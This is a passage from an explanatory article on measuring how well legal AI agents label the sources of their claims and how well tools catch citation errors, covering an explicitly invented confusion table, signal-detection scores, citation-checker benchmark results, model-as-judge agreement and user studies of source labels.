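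Nanochat's largest version has about 2.2 billion weights, too few for serious legal work. *Hubble* (2025) inserts chosen texts into the training data of open models. For some texts, it randomly picks which of two paraphrases to insert, so any preference for the inserted version must come from training. Researchers could do the same with invented court decisions by training two copies of a model on different holdings for "Case B" and checking which holding appears in each copy's memo.

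### Scoring the source reports

Suppose researchers use these methods to collect 400 claims, 100 from each true source, and the agent labels each one. The figures are invented.

| True source | Labelled contract text | Labelled retrieved authority | Labelled inference | Labelled generated completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contract text | 90 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Retrieved authority | 3 | 85 | 7 | 5 |
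| Inference | 20 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| Generated completion | 10 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| All claims | 123 | 149 | 86 | 42 |

The agent labels 90 + 85 + 60 + 30 = 265 claims correctly, an accuracy of 66 per cent. A law firm can use this figure to compare two agents on the same test, but not to predict how an agent will do on the firm's memos. If half of a memo's claims were contract text, 30 per cent retrieved authority, 15 per cent inferences and 5 per cent generated completions, the same agent would score 81 per cent, even though it would be no better at recognising invented authority.

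A lawyer looking at a claim labelled "retrieved authority" wants to know how often that label is right. This is its precision:

85 ÷ (4 + 85 + 15 + 45) = 85 ÷ 149 ≈ 57%

Of the 149 claims with this label, 45 have no source. If a firm let its lawyers skip the lookup for claims with this label, about three in ten of the claims they relied on would be generated completions. Precision also depends on the mix of claims, and in the memo just described it would be about 80 per cent.

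The rates of confusion between outside and self-generated material don't have this problem as long as the mix within each group stays the same. Contract text and retrieved authority come from outside, while the model generates inferences and completions itself. The externalising rate is the share of self-generated claims that the agent labels as contract text or retrieved authority:

(20 + 15 + 10 + 45) ÷ 200 = 45%

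The reverse rate is the share of outside material that it labels as its own:

(4 + 2 + 7 + 5) ÷ 200 = 9%

An externalising error is much more serious than a reverse error, which only makes a lawyer look up something that is really there. In an externalising error, the agent attributes words to a source when no source contains them, and in the worst case those words end up before a court.

Signal detection theory separates the agent's ability from its bias. With "external" as the signal, the hit rate is 91 per cent and the false alarm rate is 45 per cent, so:

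d' = z(0.91) − z(0.45) = 1.34 − (−0.13) ≈ 1.47

c = −½ × [1.34 + (−0.13)] ≈ −0.61

The d' shows that the agent has useful information about its sources. The negative c shows that, like Ben in the earlier example, it is too ready to credit an outside source. A firm could ask the supplier for a stricter threshold. With the same d' and a c of zero, both error rates would be about 23 per cent. With a c of +0.61, the agent would attribute only 9 per cent of its own claims to outside sources, but would treat 45 per cent of the claims that did come from sources as its own. Making both rates low would require a higher d', because no threshold could do it at the current one.

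A single d' also combines an easier task with a harder one. The agent attributes 35 per cent of inferences and 55 per cent of generated completions to an outside source. Separate d' values are about 1.7 for inferences and 1.2 for completions, so the agent is worst at telling completions from outside sources, the distinction that matters most to a lawyer. With 100 completions, the margin of error on the 55 per cent is about ten points either way, and wider if many of the claims come from the same few memos.

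None of these scores counts limiting clauses that the agent left out, so omissions need a score of their own:

omission rate = required limiting clauses missing from the memos ÷ required limiting clauses in the sources

Lawyers would decide beforehand which limits each memo should include. If they list 50 and the memos include 36 of them, the omission rate is 28 per cent. Exceptions the agent invents need a separate count.

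A combined score tends to hide omissions. In the research test by Drozdov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85 per cent of the available marks, about twice the share of questions it passed. Across the thirteen models, 29.5 per cent of answers missed at least one element that lawyers had given the highest weight, such as the central conclusion.

### Testing a citation checker

A firm may also want to test the tool that checks an agent's citations. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite for this purpose. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from real federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are statements of case holdings that language models wrote for the earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, and only 42 of them are correct.

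The errors fall into five types, and the table shows how many of each GPT-5 found when it could search a case-law database and the web.

| Type of error | How the researchers planted it | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|
| Nonexistent case | Invented reporter and numbers | 100% |
| Wrong case name | Name or reference from a different real case | 100% |
| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% |
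| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misstated content | A changed holding, plus the model-written ones | 83.2% |

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors overall (its recall) with the search tools and 58.2 per cent without them. Wrong page references were hard to detect partly because many free copies of decisions have no page numbers. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

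Only 40.8 per cent of the passages GPT-5 flagged were really wrong. The F1 score combines this precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) ≈ 55.0%

For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. The ratio would probably be worse in a lawyer's office, because errors are presumably rarer there than in LePhantomCite, where about a quarter of the citations contain one. If only five in 100 citations contained an error, and GPT-5 flagged correct citations at the same rate, it would find about four of the five errors and raise about 38 false alarms, so only about one flag in ten would be right. By the rule from Abbas and colleagues, flagging would then be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true of an invented case,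 but probably not of a page number that is off by three.

Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had the best F1 score, 68.8 per cent, with fewer false alarms but more misses than the other tool. Its precision was 76.1 per cent and its recall 62.8 per cent, and it found only 3.6 per cent of the wrong pages. A firm could reasonably prefer either tool, so the F1 score alone is a poor basis for choosing.

Many false alarms came from treating a citation's absence from a database as proof that it was invented. The test excerpts included 132 real citations that were missing from the free database CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 per cent of them as false, GPT-5 25 per cent and Claude Code 11 per cent.

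Checking is also slow. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt and reached the 30-step limit on almost 30 per cent of them. The excerpts average about three and a half citations, so a brief with 100 citations might take over 400 steps.

### Correct source, wrong law

A claim can have a perfect provenance record and still be wrong for the client. Taranukhin and Shwartz call the missing property legal warrant, and write it as a relation W(c, a, k). Here c is a claim that could change what the user does, a is the authority offered for it (or a note that there is none), and k is the legal context. The context includes the place, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user. W holds if the authority:

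- exists
- supports the claim
- applies in that context
- is current on the relevant date
- has the legal status that the answer gives it.

The main example is the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the deadline is 60 days instead of the usual 30 because the opponent is a federal agency. Suppose the court enters judgment on 1 May 2026, and an agent opens Rule 4(a)(1)(A), copies the 30-day period exactly and labels it "retrieved authority". W fails because k includes the opponent's identity, which makes the rule inapplicable, even though the label is right, the quotation matches and the rule is in force. Someone who believed the answer might give up on the appeal in early June, with several weeks left to file.

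If the opponent were a private company, the same claim and the same rule would satisfy W, with no change to the agent's text or its sources. A test of provenance alone therefore can't detect the error, and a claim record for legal advice needs to include the facts that make an authority applicable.

Taranukhin and Shwartz separately score whether the system responded suitably, for example by answering, asking for a missing fact or correcting a false assumption. A system that refused every question would make no unwarranted claims, but would not tell the user about the 60 days.

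They tried the scheme on 18 short answers to six questions. All 18 passed the checks for whether the source exists and is on topic, but only seven were suitable responses. They wrote the answers by hand to produce such differences, so the pilot shows that an answer can pass both checks and still be unsuitable, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real systems. They accept that their case would be weaker if scoring warrant rarely changed the verdict on real answers.

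### Who decides whether a claim has support?

When a test uses known sources, researchers don't have to judge where a claim came from, but someone still has to judge whether a passage supports it. Lawyers' time is expensive, and each of the 413 questions in the test by Drozdov and colleagues took about four hours of lawyers' work. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge, and then have to check how reliable its judgments are.

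Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers and three models apply 341 yes-or-no criteria to 45 answers. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the lawyers on 87.4 per cent of the criteria. It marked 66.3 per cent of them as passed and the majority marked 67.7 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 55.8 per cent by chance. This gives a kappa of (0.874 − 0.558) ÷ (1 − 0.558), or about 0.715. The other two models scored 0.726 and 0.708, while the lawyers' average was 0.644.

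The models don't necessarily judge better than the lawyers, though. The lawyers' figure appears to measure how often pairs of lawyers agreed, while the models' figures measure how often each model agreed with the majority, whose view is more stable than a single lawyer's. If pairs of lawyers agreed 83.4 per cent of the time, each lawyer would have agreed with the majority about 92 per cent of the time on average. That figure somewhat favours the lawyers because each lawyer's own vote counts towards the majority, but it is higher than any of the models' figures.

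A provenance test should also report how often its judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers, since a lenient judge makes an agent look safer than it is. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6 per cent of all the criteria. The lawyers failed only about a third of the criteria, so the model passed roughly one in six of those it should have failed. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statutes, the model judge was too strict. It wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9 per cent.

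Raina and colleagues asked three trained law students and three models to rate GPT-5.4's reasoning about freedom of expression. The models were consistent with each other but agreed only weakly with the students. Judges can share the same mistake, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

Much of the difference between these results probably comes from what the judges had to decide. Drozdov and colleagues used narrow criteria, such as whether an answer cites a particular statute, whereas Raina and colleagues asked judges to rate comprehensiveness from 1 to 5. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, also found the highest agreement on aspects with structured criteria.

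In that study, the highest and lowest marks that human reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The model's average mark was almost identical to theirs, but it could still have made large errors on individual solutions. Its marks for the correctness of the result also correlated less with the reviewers' when a model had written the solution (0.62) than when a human had (0.76), which matters here because a provenance test consists entirely of model-written text.

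Lawyers sometimes disagree because the law allows more than one reading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had three examiners and 26 models mark 15 answers from Thai bar exams. The examiners and models gave similar marks on ten of the answers. On the other five, one examiner read the marking rules differently from the other two, and none of the models reproduced that examiner's marks. Choosing the model that agrees best with a panel of lawyers would therefore tend to remove the minority view from the test.

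Taranukhin and Shwartz would record such disagreements with the label "unsettled" and report agreement separately for each kind of question. Lawyers will probably agree easily on whether a page exists, but less often on whether a conclusion follows from it. A firm could let a model decide the easy questions and have lawyers review the others, along with a sample of the claims the model accepted. The sample is necessary because Demir and Canbaz found that models sometimes accept unsupported claims even when given the full court decision.

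### Do source labels change how people check?

An accurate label is little use if nobody acts on it. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones. A label that records a claim's source in more detail might affect trust differently.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested provenance tracking with 26 researchers, who used either ordinary citations or an interface that matched each claim in an answer to evidence in the source. The detailed interface lowered their trust in the answers but barely changed how they edited the text. They liked the idea of checking claims, but time pressure, slow software and a complicated screen made this difficult. Lawyers with a filing deadline might behave similarly.

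Making checks quicker carries a risk. In *HoT* (2025), highlights linked the facts in an answer to the facts in the question. People took nearly 25 per cent less time to decide whether the answer was right, but the highlights also made them more likely to believe it was.

Asking people what they think of a provenance tool is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch with it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) asked eight people to rate the passages, some from legal documents, that different systems offered as evidence. They judged that the paper's system gave the right amount of information 82 per cent of the time. One complained that the passages from ordinary retrieval looked "more like a search result than provenance". The ratings suggest that people would use the tool, but not that they would find more errors with it.

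There is some evidence that checking sources helps the people who do it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who verified the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that links to sources could help or mislead, because some people will open them and find mistakes while others will take them as a sign of credibility. It cites an earlier study in which people rarely clicked the links.

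Evidence about legal users comes mostly from what they report. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about legal advice from AI and found that 17.3 per cent mentioned independent checking. Other posters may have checked without mentioning it.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. The paper describes this as a reaction to bad experience, but students who check more will also find more invented citations.

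The invented table illustrates how much a sensible reader could gain from labels. Suppose a lawyer has time to check 128 of the 400 claims. If the lawyer picked at random, they would expect to reach 32 of the 100 generated completions. If they checked the 128 claims labelled "inference" or "generated completion", they would reach 45. But the other 55 completions are labelled as coming from a contract or an authority, so the lawyer would not check them. A lawyer who used to check every claim and now relied on the labels would do worse than before.

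To test provenance tracking properly, researchers would give lawyers memos with known sources and planted errors. They would randomly assign each lawyer to see no labels, ordinary links or full claim records, and set a realistic time limit. They would count the errors each group caught and the correct claims it removed, and measure how long it took. The labels should be wrong as often as the agent's own labels are, because an experiment with perfect labels couldn't show how often a wrong one stops a lawyer from checking.
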